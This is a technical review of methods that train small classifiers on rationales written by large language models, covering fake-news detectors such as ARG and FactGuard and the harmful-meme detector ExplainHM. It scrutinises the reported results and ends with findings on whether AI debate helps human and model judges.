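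But putting the rationale first doesn't guarantee that it affects the answer. In SCOTT, the student trained on human rationales wrote a rationale before each answer, but the rationale had little effect on the answer. Lee and colleagues compared two maths students. On problems both could solve, the student trained on solutions written towards a known answer stated its answer early 9.4 percentage points more often than the other.

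*Mitigating Query Shortcuts in Chain-of-Thought with Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) describes a way to make a model's answers depend more on its rationales without retraining. The paper warns that this can amplify errors when a rationale is wrong, and that stronger dependence doesn't prove that the rationale reflects the model's internal reasoning.

One compromise is to choose the order of answer and rationale for each question. In *Distilling Reasoning Ability from Large Language Models with Adaptive Thinking* (2024), a revised version of their paper, Chen and colleagues stopped matching meanings and trained one student in each order. They assigned each training question to the order that gave the lower loss, then trained a new student with an added module that learns to choose the order.

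They also applied the idea to SCOTT, on four tasks with two students each. Average accuracy was 35.7% with the rationale first, 36.6% with the answer first and 39.3% with the adaptive order. In the answer-first order, SCOTT's counterfactual training loses its purpose, because the answer no longer follows a rationale. The adaptive student's output order at least shows whether an explanation came before the answer. But the module chooses the order from the question alone, so it can't account for a false claim in the rationale that the student then writes.

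## A fake-news detector that learns how far to trust each rationale (ARG)

A student model can discount a false claim in a rationale only if it receives the rationale before it answers. ARG (adaptive rationale guidance) is a fake-news detector whose student, BERT, receives each news item with two rationales from GPT-3.5 and learns how much weight to give each rationale. In *Bad Actor, Good Advisor* (2023), Hu, Sheng and colleagues designed ARG after finding that GPT-3.5 was poor at detecting fake news but often gave usable reasons.

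### GPT-3.5 against BERT

Hu and colleagues used two public datasets and split each by date, so that the test items were newer than the training items.

| Dataset | Training items | Test items (real / fake) |
|---|---|---|
| Weibo21, Chinese social media posts | 5,204 | 1,137 / 814 |
| GossipCop, English celebrity news | 3,884 | 1,024 / 234 |

They trained BERT on the labels alone and prompted GPT-3.5 in four ways, without training it for the task. The table gives macro-F1 scores.

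| System | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, no examples | 0.676 | 0.568 |
| GPT-3.5, no examples, step by step | 0.677 | 0.666 |
| GPT-3.5, four examples | 0.725 | 0.697 |
| GPT-3.5, four examples, step by step | 0.681 | 0.702 |
| BERT | 0.753 | 0.765 |

BERT beat GPT-3.5 on both datasets, whichever prompt GPT-3.5 was given. BERT had learned from thousands of labelled items, while GPT-3.5 had seen at most four, so the result mostly reflects the value of training on the task. On the English news, GPT-3.5's best prompt gave an accuracy of 81.3%, slightly below the 81.4% that labelling every item real would have scored.

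GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but celebrity news is still hard for newer models. DeepSeek-V3.2 was right on only 69% of a balanced set of GossipCop stories in tests by Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?*

### Which rationales to keep

To assess how useful GPT-3.5's step-by-step rationales were, Hu and colleagues sorted the rationales for 500 items from each dataset by hand. A rationale could belong to more than one group.

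| Basis of the rationale | Share of items (Chinese / English) | Macro-F1 of the verdicts (Chinese / English) |
|---|---|---|
| Writing style | 65% / 71% | 0.706 / 0.653 |
| Common sense | 71% / 60% | 0.698 / 0.680 |
| Remembered facts | 17% / 24% | 0.629 / 0.626 |
| Other | 4% / 8% | 0.649 / 0.704 |

GPT-3.5's verdicts were least accurate when its rationales relied on remembered facts. One post claimed that a Communist Party congress had just lowered the marriage age to 18. GPT-3.5 wrote that Chinese law already allowed marriage at 18 and called the post real. The legal ages are 22 for men and 20 for women. Hu and colleagues attribute such errors to hallucination, so ARG uses only rationales based on style and common sense.

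That choice rests on only about 85 Chinese and 120 English items that had rationales based on facts, so each score has a standard error of roughly four or five points. Each score differs from GPT-3.5's overall score with the same prompt (0.677 and 0.666) by about the same amount. It still makes sense to leave these rationales out, because the student can't check them.

Next, they prompted GPT-3.5 to judge every test item from one perspective at a time. Its verdicts based on common sense scored 0.678 on the Chinese news and 0.698 on the English, and those based on style scored 0.667 and 0.611. A majority vote among these two verdicts and BERT's scored 0.735 and 0.724, which is worse than BERT alone, because the two weaker verdicts could outvote BERT's.

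An oracle that picked a correct verdict whenever at least one of the three was correct would score 0.908 and 0.878. These scores are a poor guide to what any real detector could reach, although Hu and colleagues treat them as a sign of how much a selective combination could gain. An oracle can score well even when two of the three verdicts are random. BERT was wrong on 24.6% of the Chinese items. If two coin tosses replaced GPT-3.5's verdicts, both would also be wrong on a quarter of those items, and the oracle would be right 94% of the time.

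### How ARG weighs a rationale

GPT-3.5 writes the two rationales without seeing the true label, both in training and in use, so ARG avoids answer leakage. The network then handles each rationale in the same way:

1. One BERT model turns the news into lists of numbers, one list per token, and a second BERT model does the same for the rationale.
2. Cross-attention, described below, combines the two texts into a summary of the news guided by the rationale, **a**, and a summary of the rationale guided by the news, **b**.
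3. A small network, the verdict predictor, reads the rationale alone and predicts which verdict GPT-3.5 gave with it. This is meant to teach the student what the rationale is arguing for.
4. Another small network, the usefulness evaluator, reads **b** and predicts whether GPT-3.5's verdict was correct.
5. A third small network also reads **b** and produces a weight, w, which multiplies **a**.

Cross-attention lets one text decide which parts of another matter. Its formula is

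attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Q comes from the text that guides the attention, K and V come from the text being attended to, and d is the length of the lists. Multiplying Q by K scores every pair of tokens, and softmax turns the scores into proportions that add up to one. For **a**, Q comes from the rationale, and K and V come from the news. If the rationale is about an urgent tone, the words "Don't buy cherries anymore!" might get most of the weight in **a**. For **b**, the roles are reversed.

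The classifier receives a weighted sum, where **n** is a summary of the news alone and the subscripts stand for style and common sense:

c₀**n** + c₁w₁**a**₁ (style) + c₂w₂**a**₂ (common sense)

The constants c₀, c₁ and c₂ lie between 0 and 1. ARG learns them in training and then uses the same ones for every item, whereas w₁ and w₂ change from item to item. The whole network trains on

total loss = label loss + β₁ × usefulness losses + β₂ × verdict losses

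Each term is a cross-entropy, with one usefulness loss and one verdict loss per rationale.

Separate layers compute the weight w and the usefulness score, and the score is not used in the final sum. Training the evaluator can affect w only indirectly, by changing **b**, which both layers take as input. Under these formulas, a rationale could still get a high weight even if the evaluator gave it a 5% chance of being right.

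Going by the equations, the rationale's content also never reaches the classifier directly. Since **a** consists of numbers from the news, a rationale can change only how much each part of the news counts. An invented denial from the weather service could draw attention to the wrong words in the shark post, but the classifier would not receive the denial itself as evidence.

### One item through the network

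One of the fake items claims that detailed photos of the hurdler Liu Xiang's tendon surgery have leaked, and appeals for readers' sympathy. GPT-3.5 classified it as real when asked only for a verdict. In its common-sense rationale, it wrote that photos of real operations don't usually become public, and in its style rationale, it described the language as emotional and written to attract attention.

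Suppose GPT-3.5 concluded "fake" from common sense but "real" from style, because fans write emotionally about an injured athlete. For simplicity, let each summary be a single number, the log-odds of "fake" based on that summary. The numbers are invented.

| Summary | Log-odds of "fake" | Weight for this item (w) | Constant (c) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News alone | −0.4 | – | 0.8 | −0.32 |
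| News guided by common sense | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.26 |
| News guided by style | −1.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.18 |

The total is 0.76, which gives a 68% chance of "fake". The student would have classified the item as real from the news alone. With both item weights at 1, the total would be 0.48 and the chance 62%, so the weights raise the chance of "fake" here but don't change the classification.

Because the item is fake, the usefulness evaluator's training target would be 1 for the common-sense rationale and 0 for the style rationale. If the evaluator predicted 0.8 and 0.35, its losses would be 0.22 and 0.43. The table omits these predictions because the classifier doesn't use them.

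### What the scoring of usefulness adds

Hu and colleagues used macro-F1 to compare ARG with simpler versions of itself and with plain concatenation, which joins the numbers representing the news and the rationales and passes them to a classifier.

| System | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, no rationales | 0.753 | 0.765 |
| BERT with rationales, plain concatenation | 0.767 | 0.777 |
| ARG without verdict predictor or usefulness evaluator | 0.769 | 0.780 |
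| ARG without verdict predictor | 0.773 | 0.786 |
| ARG without usefulness evaluator | 0.781 | 0.782 |
| ARG | 0.784 | 0.790 |

ARG beat BERT by 3.1 points on the Chinese news and 2.5 on the English. Giving BERT the rationales accounted for nearly half of the improvement. Removing the usefulness evaluator lowered ARG's scores by only 0.3 points on the Chinese news and 0.8 on the English, or about six correct answers on each dataset.

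The paper calls the loss from removing either part significant, but it reports no statistical tests or repeated runs. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so a difference of six answers could easily be chance. ARG's full lead over BERT is less likely to be chance, since it got about 60 more Chinese items and 20 more English items right. Its scores on the English news imply that it still missed about 90 of the 234 fake stories.

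The evaluator's small effect isn't surprising, because judging whether GPT-3.5's verdict is correct is the same problem as judging the news. If GPT-3.5 labels an item "real" and the evaluator estimates a 20% chance that this is correct, the implied chance that the item is fake is 80%. The evaluator's training targets follow from the true label and GPT-3.5's verdict, so they give the student a second way to train on the task but no new information about the news.

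It is also unclear whether ARG learned to discount bad rationales. Hu and colleagues don't report the evaluator's accuracy or whether the weights fall when GPT-3.5 is wrong, which would be the direct test.

Of the items that ARG got right and BERT got wrong, GPT-3.5 was right from at least one perspective on 79.6% and from both on 43.3%. That suggests ARG was using the rationales, though some overlap with GPT-3.5's correct verdicts would occur anyway. Judging by the oracle's score, at least one of GPT-3.5's verdicts was right for about 63% of the Chinese items that BERT got wrong, so the overlap on that dataset would have been about the same if ARG had ignored the rationales and corrected a random selection of BERT's errors.

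In the other 20.4% of newly correct cases, GPT-3.5 was wrong from both perspectives. Hu and colleagues speculate that ARG drew some "new knowledge" from the wrong judgments. A model that had learned when to discount GPT-3.5's judgments would produce such cases, but so would ordinary variation in training, since two BERT models trained on the same labels from different random starts also get different items right. Comparing ARG with a second BERT run would have shown how many of these cases ordinary variation could account for.

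### ARG-D, which needs no rationale in use

ARG has to call GPT-3.5 for every item it judges, so Hu and colleagues distilled it into ARG-D, which reads only the news item. ARG-D starts with ARG's trained news encoder and classifier, and a new module replaces every part that used the rationales. Training reduces both the label loss and the mean squared difference between the features that ARG-D and ARG pass to their classifiers.

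So the student learns to imitate the effect a rationale had on ARG without having to write one. ARG-D has the same inputs in training and in use, unlike the toxic-message classifier described earlier.

ARG-D scored 0.771 on the Chinese news and 0.778 on the English, keeping 58% and 52% of ARG's gain over BERT. It also did slightly better than plain concatenation, which needs GPT-3.5 for every news item. But ARG-D has a module that BERT lacks and went through a second round of training. Without a BERT model that had both advantages but no rationales, it is hard to say how much of the gain came from GPT-3.5's reasoning.

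A platform could also use both versions. In a simulation on the Chinese news, Hu and colleagues used ARG-D for most items and ARG for the 23% on which ARG-D was least confident. This combination scored 0.784, the same as using ARG for everything, while sending 77% fewer items to GPT-3.5. They seem to have chosen the 23% using the test results, so a platform that set its cut-off in advance might do a little worse.

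### FactGuard's test of the evaluator

*FactGuard* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a direct successor to ARG, replaces the style rationale with a summary. A language model reduces each item to its topic and main events, which removes the writing style that a forger could imitate. The detector compares this summary with GPT-3.5's common-sense rationale, taken from ARG's published data. The paper reports macro-F1 scores of 0.801 on the Chinese news and 0.805 on the English. A distilled version that reads only the news scored 0.788 and 0.790, about the same as the full ARG.

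They criticise ARG for relying on whether GPT-3.5's verdicts are correct, which is known only in training. Their own module has two branches. Training pushes one branch's predicted weight towards zero and the other's towards GPT-3.5's verdict (1 for "fake", 0 for "real"). The idea is that a common-sense rationale is most valuable when it contains a contradiction that GPT-3.5 has found. As in ARG, though, separate layers produce the weights that this loss trains and the weights that multiply the summaries.

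An ablation in the same paper tests ARG's evaluator inside a different network:

| Version of FactGuard | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| No usefulness module | 0.778 | 0.780 |
| ARG's usefulness module | 0.782 | 0.775 |
| FactGuard's own module | 0.801 | 0.805 |

ARG's module raised the score by 0.4 points on one dataset and lowered it by 0.5 on the other, which supports the view that it adds little. FactGuard's module seems to add over two points, but the FactGuard paper used a single random seed and searched for the best loss weights for the full system. If the reduced versions didn't get the same tuning, part of the gap comes from the difference in tuning.

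### A large lead that is hard to compare

*Generate First, Then Sample* (2025), by Tong, Gu and colleagues, reports a much bigger improvement over ARG. Its detector scores a macro-F1 of 0.880 on Weibo21 and 0.914 on GossipCop, compared with the 0.784 and 0.790 published for ARG. The detector doesn't use rationales. A language model rewrites each fake training item in three styles, and a second system learns by trial and error how much fake news to include in training.

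The scores can't come from ARG's GossipCop test set. With 92.5% accuracy on that set's 1,258 stories, the detector would have made about 94 errors. Even if it had caught all 234 fake stories, its F1 for fake news would have been about 0.83, below the 0.883 that the paper reports. The paper lists the same numbers of test items as ARG but also mentions fixing the ratio of real to fake news, for example at one to one. Its GossipCop scores imply that between 28% and 36% of the test stories were fake, compared with 19% in ARG's test set.

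A high F1 for fake news is easier to reach when more of the stories are fake. If 30% of the stories were fake and ARG's error rates stayed the same, its F1 for fake news would rise from 0.65 to about 0.70. Its macro-F1 would hardly change, however, so the different mix of stories doesn't explain most of the lead.

The Weibo21 scores are also inconsistent. Tong and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.899 and F1 scores of 0.875 and 0.884 for the two classes. Accuracy is a weighted average of the two F1 scores, so one set of predictions can't produce an accuracy higher than both. Without the generated news, their system scored only 0.634 and 0.725, well below the plain BERT in the same paper. Running ARG on their test items would show whether the lead is real.

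### Gating explanations of rewritten news

The clearest evidence for learned weighting comes from a newer design in *Leveraging LLM-Generated Explanations for Detecting Emotionally Rewritten Fake News* (2026). Guo, He and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite test articles to sound joyful, angry, sad or happy without changing their claims. They also asked it for "extra information" about each original article, which they gave to the detector as an explanation.

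Their detector builds on SheepDog, an earlier system that trains on articles rewritten in several styles and uses no explanations. To add the explanation, the new detector calculates a gate, g, for every number in every token's list:

combined = g × explanation + (1 − g) × news

Each g lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the detector ignores the explanation, and at 1 it replaces the corresponding number from the news with the one from the explanation. ARG has a single weight per rationale, whereas this detector can use part of an explanation and ignore the rest. The explanation's content also reaches the classifier directly. The gate learns from its effect on the detector's errors, so it needs no labels for usefulness.

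The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over the four kinds of rewriting. The score for each kind is an average of ten training runs. PolitiFact and LUN consist mainly of political news.

| System | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARG, given GPT-4o's explanations | 71.8 | 68.8 | 79.4 |
| SheepDog, no explanations | 78.0 | 75.4 | 87.1 |
| SheepDog with explanations, no gate | 76.8 | 75.8 | 84.7 |
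| SheepDog with explanations and gate | 78.6 | 75.3 | 88.2 |

On LUN, adding explanations without a gate lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, while adding them with the gate raised it by 1.1 points. The 3.5-point difference is unlikely to be chance, since LUN has 1,500 test articles. The gate made almost no difference on GossipCop. On PolitiFact, the gain of 1.8 points amounts to fewer than two of the 90 test articles. Adding a training term that makes the numbers for an article and its explanation more alike raised accuracy by less than a point on each dataset.

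ARG came last on all three datasets, but the comparison was unfair to it. GPT-4o's explanations contain background information, but GPT-4o wasn't asked for a verdict, which ARG needs to train both its verdict predictor and its usefulness evaluator. Guo and colleagues don't explain how they trained those parts.

The gated detector also had an advantage that a platform might lack, because GPT-4o wrote each explanation from the original article, before any emotional rewriting. A platform that received only the angry version would have to request an explanation of that version, and the anger might affect the explanation too.

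## Opposed rationales for every meme (ExplainHM)

ARG can discount a rationale for the wrong verdict, but it can't supply an argument that its teacher never wrote. In *Towards Explainable Harmful Meme Detection through Multimodal Debate between Large Language Models*, Lin, Luo and colleagues (2024) give the example of a harmful meme that shows Jesus on the cross with the words "the original scarecrow". When they asked a large model directly whether the meme was harmless or harmful, it tended to call the meme a playful comparison and wrote a rationale to match. A student that received only this rationale would not learn why the meme might offend Christians.

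ExplainHM prompts ChatGPT for two rationales for every meme, one for "harmless" and one for "harmful", regardless of which label is correct. Given the label "harmful", ChatGPT wrote that the word "scarecrow" could mock the religious significance of the crucifixion, a point the direct answer had missed. A small student model then takes the meme and both rationales as input and classifies the meme as harmless or harmful.

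### How ExplainHM works

The main version uses LLaVA, a 2023 model with 13 billion parameters that accepts images as well as text. Each meme goes through four steps:

1. LLaVA receives the image, the meme's text and the label "harmless", with an instruction to explain that label using background knowledge.
2. LLaVA receives the same meme and instruction with the label "harmful".
3. LLaVA receives the meme with both rationales, the harmless one first, and chooses a label.
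4. The student, a T5 model with about 220 million parameters, reads the meme's text followed by the two rationales, starting with the one for the label that LLaVA chose. It combines this text with the image and outputs "harmful" or "harmless".

Lin and colleagues call the first two steps a debate, although neither rationale responds to the other. The student trains only to predict the true label:

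loss = average of ℓ(f(x, r₁, r₂), y)

Here x is the meme's text and image, r₁ is the rationale that LLaVA preferred, and r₂ is the other. Because the rationales are inputs, a platform would have to run LLaVA three times for every new meme. It would also get an explanation to show users, since ExplainHM outputs the rationale for the label the student chose.

The student receives LLaVA's verdict only through the order of the rationales. Lin and colleagues argue that this order focuses the student's training on memes that LLaVA misjudged. The loss gives every meme the same weight, so any effect must be indirect. If the student learned to predict the label supported by the first rationale, its loss would be larger on memes that LLaVA had misjudged.

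The order can also affect how much of the rationales fits in the student's input. That input holds 512 tokens, and each rationale can be up to 256 tokens long, so when both are long, the end of the less preferred one is cut off.

### Why opposed rationales might cancel a slant

A teacher that leans towards "harmless" will usually write a rationale only for that label. Requesting both rationales gives the student the argument about the crucifixion whichever way the teacher leans.

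This design also avoids answer leakage. Every meme comes with one rationale for each label, both in training and in use, and LLaVA never sees the true label. The student therefore can't find the answer by checking which side a rationale takes. It has to judge the content, including which argument is better.

A simple model shows what the student could gain from this. Suppose each rationale has a quality score, and let d be the score of the "harmful" rationale minus the score of the "harmless" one. The argument for the true label is better by δ on average, the teacher's lean adds b to the "harmless" side, and d also varies at random with a standard deviation of σ. If that variation follows a normal distribution and the two kinds of meme are equally common, then

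log-odds of "harmful" = 2δ(d + b)/σ²

A constant lean does no damage once the student has learned b from the true labels, because the student can add b back. If δ, b and σ all equal 1, a reader who always picks the better argument is right on 98% of harmless memes and 50% of harmful ones. A student that has learned b is right on 84% of both.

The formula also shows two ways the method can fail. If the teacher argues equally well for either label, δ is zero and the student learns nothing from comparing the arguments. If the lean varies from meme to meme in ways the student can't recognise, it acts like extra random variation and increases σ. A single value of b would not correct a lean like Hy4's leniency towards abuse of women.

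A teacher model's own beliefs can affect how well it argues. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models argue more persuasively for positions that match their beliefs. One meme that ExplainHM misclassified shows a boy eating cotton candy with the words "you mean i don't have to pick it?!?", a racist joke about picking cotton. The teacher, LLaVA, was given the label "harmful" in its prompt but still wrote that the meme was harmless fun, so the student received two rationales for "harmless" and chose that label.

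Some evidence suggests that arguments for wrong labels are weaker. Lin and colleagues found a few memes whose official labels looked wrong, and LLaVA's rationales for those labels tended to be vague, such as the claim that a meme promoted "a harmful and potentially harmful message". A student could learn to recognise such empty phrases, but a few examples don't show how often they occur.

### Whether the second rationale helps

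Lin and colleagues used the same three datasets as for Mr.Harm, their earlier system. The table gives macro-F1 in per cent for the full system and for versions that change what the student reads. The last row has no student and uses LLaVA's own choice as the verdict.

| Rationales given to the student | Harm-C | Harm-P | FHM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both, LLaVA's preference first (ExplainHM) | 86.41 | 90.72 | 75.39 |
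| Both, harmless always first | 84.80 | 88.43 | 70.94 |
| Both, harmful always first | 84.51 | 90.17 | 70.00 |
| Only the one LLaVA preferred | 84.80 | 89.37 | 73.24 |
| Only the harmless one | 84.78 | 88.74 | 72.26 |
| Only the harmful one | 81.76 | 89.05 | 69.55 |
| None | 81.44 | 88.17 | 73.41 |
| LLaVA judging alone from both | 56.17 | 52.59 | 56.61 |

On FHM, the hate-speech dataset, the full system labelled ten more memes correctly than the student without rationales. When the student was given both rationales, with the one arguing for harmless always first, it got 11 fewer right. Opposed rationales therefore helped on this dataset only when LLaVA ordered them, and LLaVA's choices were right on just 57% of the memes, compared with 50% for guessing.

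On Harm-C, the COVID-19 dataset, the fixed order did help, with eight more memes classified correctly than without rationales. But the harmless rationale alone led to seven more correct classifications, so adding the opposing rationale increased the total by one.

The fairest test of the second rationale is to compare the full system with the version that reads only the rationale LLaVA prefers, because the student receives LLaVA's verdict in both. The full system classified five more memes correctly on Harm-C and 11 more on FHM.

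These differences are small for test sets of this size. Harm-C has 354 test memes, Harm-P 355 and FHM 500, so the full system's accuracies of 87.0%, 90.7% and 75.6% have standard errors of 1.8, 1.5 and 1.9 points. The full system beats the version without rationales by 3.7 points of accuracy on Harm-C and 2.0 on FHM, and each difference has a standard error of about 2.7 points if the two systems' errors are unrelated. Comparing the systems meme by meme would reduce the uncertainty, but Lin and colleagues don't report this.

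On FHM, accuracy was 4.2 points higher with LLaVA's ordering than with the harmless rationale always first, which is surprisingly large for such a weak signal. If LLaVA's preference were equally reliable on every meme and independent of the student's errors, it could help only on memes where the student was otherwise guessing, and it could raise accuracy on those by at most 7 points. To gain 4.2 points overall, the student would have to be guessing on at least 60% of the memes. Without LLaVA's preference, it would then get at most 70% right (half of that 60% and all of the other 40%), but it got 71.4% with the fixed order.

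So LLaVA's preference would have to be much more reliable on some recognisable kind of meme, or the gain must come from something else, with chance an obvious candidate. Lin and colleagues describe their scores as averages over ten runs, as they did for Mr.Harm, but the FHM accuracies for their own system and its variants again look like single runs, since all are multiples of 0.2 points. The scores also vary unpredictably with the size of the student model. A T5 with about 60 million parameters scored 87.44 on Harm-C, a point above the main version, but only 71.07 on FHM.

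Another problem with the results on Harm-P, the US politics dataset, is that the student without rationales may have been scored on a different set of memes from four of the other versions. Its accuracy of 88.17% is 313 of the 355 test memes. The four versions with one rationale or with the harmless one first have accuracies that can't come from 355 memes but do match whole numbers out of 320. Because of this possible mismatch, small gaps in accuracy on Harm-P are weak evidence that one version is better than another.

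The version without rationales is also less well matched to ExplainHM than it appears. Its six scores are identical to those in Mr.Harm's ablation, so Lin and colleagues probably reused them. Mr.Harm's student went through the labelled memes 30 times and ExplainHM's went through them 20 times, which may have made the difference in scores larger or smaller.

Opposed rationales most clearly improved LLaVA's own classifications. When Lin and colleagues asked it to classify memes directly, its accuracy on Harm-P was 49.8% and its macro-F1 was 34.9, which means it gave nearly every meme the same label. After reading both rationales, it reached 56.1% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 52.6. Macro-F1 also rose on the other two datasets, and on all three when ChatGPT replaced LLaVA. Reading both rationales seems to have made LLaVA less likely to repeat one label, but it still performed poorly. Its accuracy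 on Harm-C was 58.2%, below the 65.0% it would have scored by calling every meme harmless.

### ExplainHM against Mr.Harm

Lin and colleagues report macro-F1 gains of 2.5 to 3.7 points over the best earlier systems in their comparison, but the lead is much smaller when Mr.Harm, which they left out, is included.

| System | Teacher | Harm-C | Harm-P | FHM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mr.Harm | ChatGPT | 85.43 | 89.57 | 75.10 |
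| ExplainHM | LLaVA | 86.41 | 90.72 | 75.39 |
| ExplainHM | ChatGPT | 85.22 | 89.98 | 76.39 |

With LLaVA as its teacher, ExplainHM leads by 0.98, 1.15 and 0.29 points. The lead on FHM is a difference of one meme. The change of teacher could explain gaps of this size, because LLaVA receives the image itself, whereas Lin and colleagues gave Mr.Harm's teacher only a caption.

When ChatGPT is the teacher for both, ExplainHM scores 0.21 points lower than Mr.Harm on Harm-C and 0.41 and 1.29 points higher on the other two datasets. Even this comparison isn't perfectly matched, because LLaVA wrote the captions ChatGPT received for ExplainHM and an older program wrote those for Mr.Harm.

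If the two systems are about equally accurate, Mr.Harm is the better choice for a platform that only wants labels. It doesn't need rationales once it is trained, so it avoids running a 13-billion-parameter model three times for each meme.

Newer systems score higher than either. *TRACE* (Koushik, Treharne and colleagues, 2026) reports an accuracy of 80.7% on FHM. *SGoT-R1* (Wang, Su and colleagues) reports an improvement of 8.9% over earlier methods, but it lists 1,000 test memes for FHM where Lin and colleagues used 500, so the scores aren't directly comparable. SGoT-R1 collects many interpretations of each meme without assigning them sides. A large model plays social media users from ten occupational groups, and each simulated user interprets the meme. The student learns to write a summary of where these interpretations agree and differ, and then to give the label. Once trained, it doesn't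 need the simulated users.

### What a rationale written to order explains

ExplainHM is also meant to give people readable explanations. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 rate explanations of 3,000 harmful FHM memes from 1 to 5, and ten professional annotators rated explanations of 50. GPT-4 and the annotators also rated explanations written by people for an earlier study. Each cell in the table gives GPT-4's average followed by the annotators'.

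| Criterion | LLaVA | ChatGPT | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | 4.07 / 4.05 | 4.94 / 4.01 | 2.27 / 2.64 |
| Readability | 4.71 / 3.99 | 4.98 / 3.95 | 2.36 / 3.96 |
| Soundness | 4.25 / 3.81 | 4.87 / 3.97 | 2.99 / 2.94 |
| Conciseness | 3.93 / 3.25 | 3.19 / 3.12 | 4.07 / 4.30 |
| Persuasiveness | 4.03 / 3.75 | 4.82 / 3.76 | 2.64 / 2.78 |

The generated rationales scored higher than the human-written ones on informativeness, soundness and persuasiveness, but they were about ten times as long. The human explanations averaged 14 words, which leaves little room for background. GPT-4 also rated ChatGPT's rationales much higher than LLaVA's on most criteria, whereas the annotators rated the two almost equally. Lin and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 is biased towards text from a related model.

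None of the five criteria measures whether a rationale is true. Soundness comes closest, but it was defined as seeming "valid and logical". All the rated memes were harmful, so the ratings cover only arguments for the right label. If raters gave equally high marks to the rationales for "harmless" on the same memes, a high score would not indicate that an explanation was correct.

Some rationales for wrong verdicts read well. One meme shows two laughing people with the words "our dad is a potato farmer", and mocks people with intellectual disabilities. ExplainHM labelled it harmless and output LLaVA's explanation that it was a playful joke about the father's job. A rationale can also support the right label for the wrong reason. Another meme reduces women to making sandwiches and ironing. LLaVA's rationale for labelling it harmful was that it made light of domestic violence, which has nothing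 to do with the joke.

Even a sound rationale may explain little about why the student chose its label. LLaVA wrote the rationale before the student chose, so the text would have been the same whichever label the student picked. The student is trained only to label memes correctly, so it may rely on the image, the meme's text or a phrase in the opposing rationale. On FHM, a student given no rationales was nearly as accurate. To find out whether a rationale had affected a label, Lin and colleagues would have had to change the rationale's content and see whether the label changed.

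ExplainHM's rationale is therefore best read as an argument for the verdict. It can still be useful to a moderator, particularly next to the argument for the other side. In another test, ten people labelled 100 memes, half of them harmful, with an average accuracy of 58.50%. When they saw the same memes with both rationales, their average accuracy rose to 77.52%. The second figure can't be the average of ten complete sets of 100 answers, which would be a multiple of 0.1%, but a few missing answers wouldn't explain a gain of 19 points.

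Part of the gain may come from seeing the memes a second time, and part from background facts that either rationale could have supplied. No group saw only one rationale, so the test can't separate these effects from the benefit of comparing two. The test also showed people both rationales, whereas ExplainHM gives its users only the rationale for the label it chose.

### Whether a judge benefits from hearing both sides

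Research on supervising advanced AI has tested the comparison that Lin and colleagues left out. In this research, "debate" means that two models argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge decides. Debate is usually compared with a single adviser that argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) contains the best-known early result in favour of debate. The questions, each with two possible answers, were about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judges couldn't.

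| Judge | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. This raised the judge's accuracy in debates because it helped the side with the right answer more than the other side. Doing the same for single advisers, who had no opponent, lowered accuracy.

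However, these debaters had evidence that the judge lacked, and a program checked their quotations against the story. They also replied to each other over three rounds. A student in ExplainHM can see the meme itself and gets no verified quotations.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) later tested claims on which people had firm opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, they asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19 with help from GPT-4o, which cited sources. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate, but went from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser. Participants who started with the right answer kept it only 49.3% of the time when a single adviser argued for the wrong one. When ExplainHM's verdict is wrong, a moderator who sees only its chosen rationale is in a similar position.

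The newest evidence on model judges is less favourable. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known facts about science and technology, without any hidden text. The table gives the judge's accuracy in per cent before and after reading a debate.

| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
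| People | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85 | 90.40 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93 | 95.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84 | 91.33 |
| GPT-4o | 86.36 | 84.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26 | 78.95 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

Debate clearly helped people, while a single adviser made them slightly worse, taking them from 51.25% to 48.75%. About half of the participants began with a mistaken view of the general topic, which helps explain the low starting point. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, so the final 57.6% has a standard error of about 5 points and isn't clearly better than guessing.

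In the table, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Debate reduced Gemma's accuracy from fairly high to no better than chance. Gemma is the smallest of these judges, though still far larger than ExplainHM's student. But it wasn't trained on the task, whereas ExplainHM's student learned from thousands of labelled memes. Such training might teach a small model to resist a fluent argument for the wrong side, but Carro and colleagues didn't test this.

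They tested whether debate corrects a judge's bias. They instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either a true or a false general belief about each topic, then had it judge specific claims. Debate raised its accuracy from 91.4% to 93.4% under true beliefs but lowered it from 13.1% to 8.1% under false ones, so reading both sides seems to have reinforced the belief it already held. This doesn't happen with every model. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy under false beliefs rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, though its judgments still usually followed the false belief.

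*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) suggests reasons why discussion can make model judges less reliable. A persuasive model may win with a plausible fallacy, and an early argument may anchor the rest of the discussion. Anchoring could matter in ExplainHM, where LLaVA always reads the harmless rationale first, although Lin and colleagues say that swapping the order of the rationales made little difference to its verdicts.

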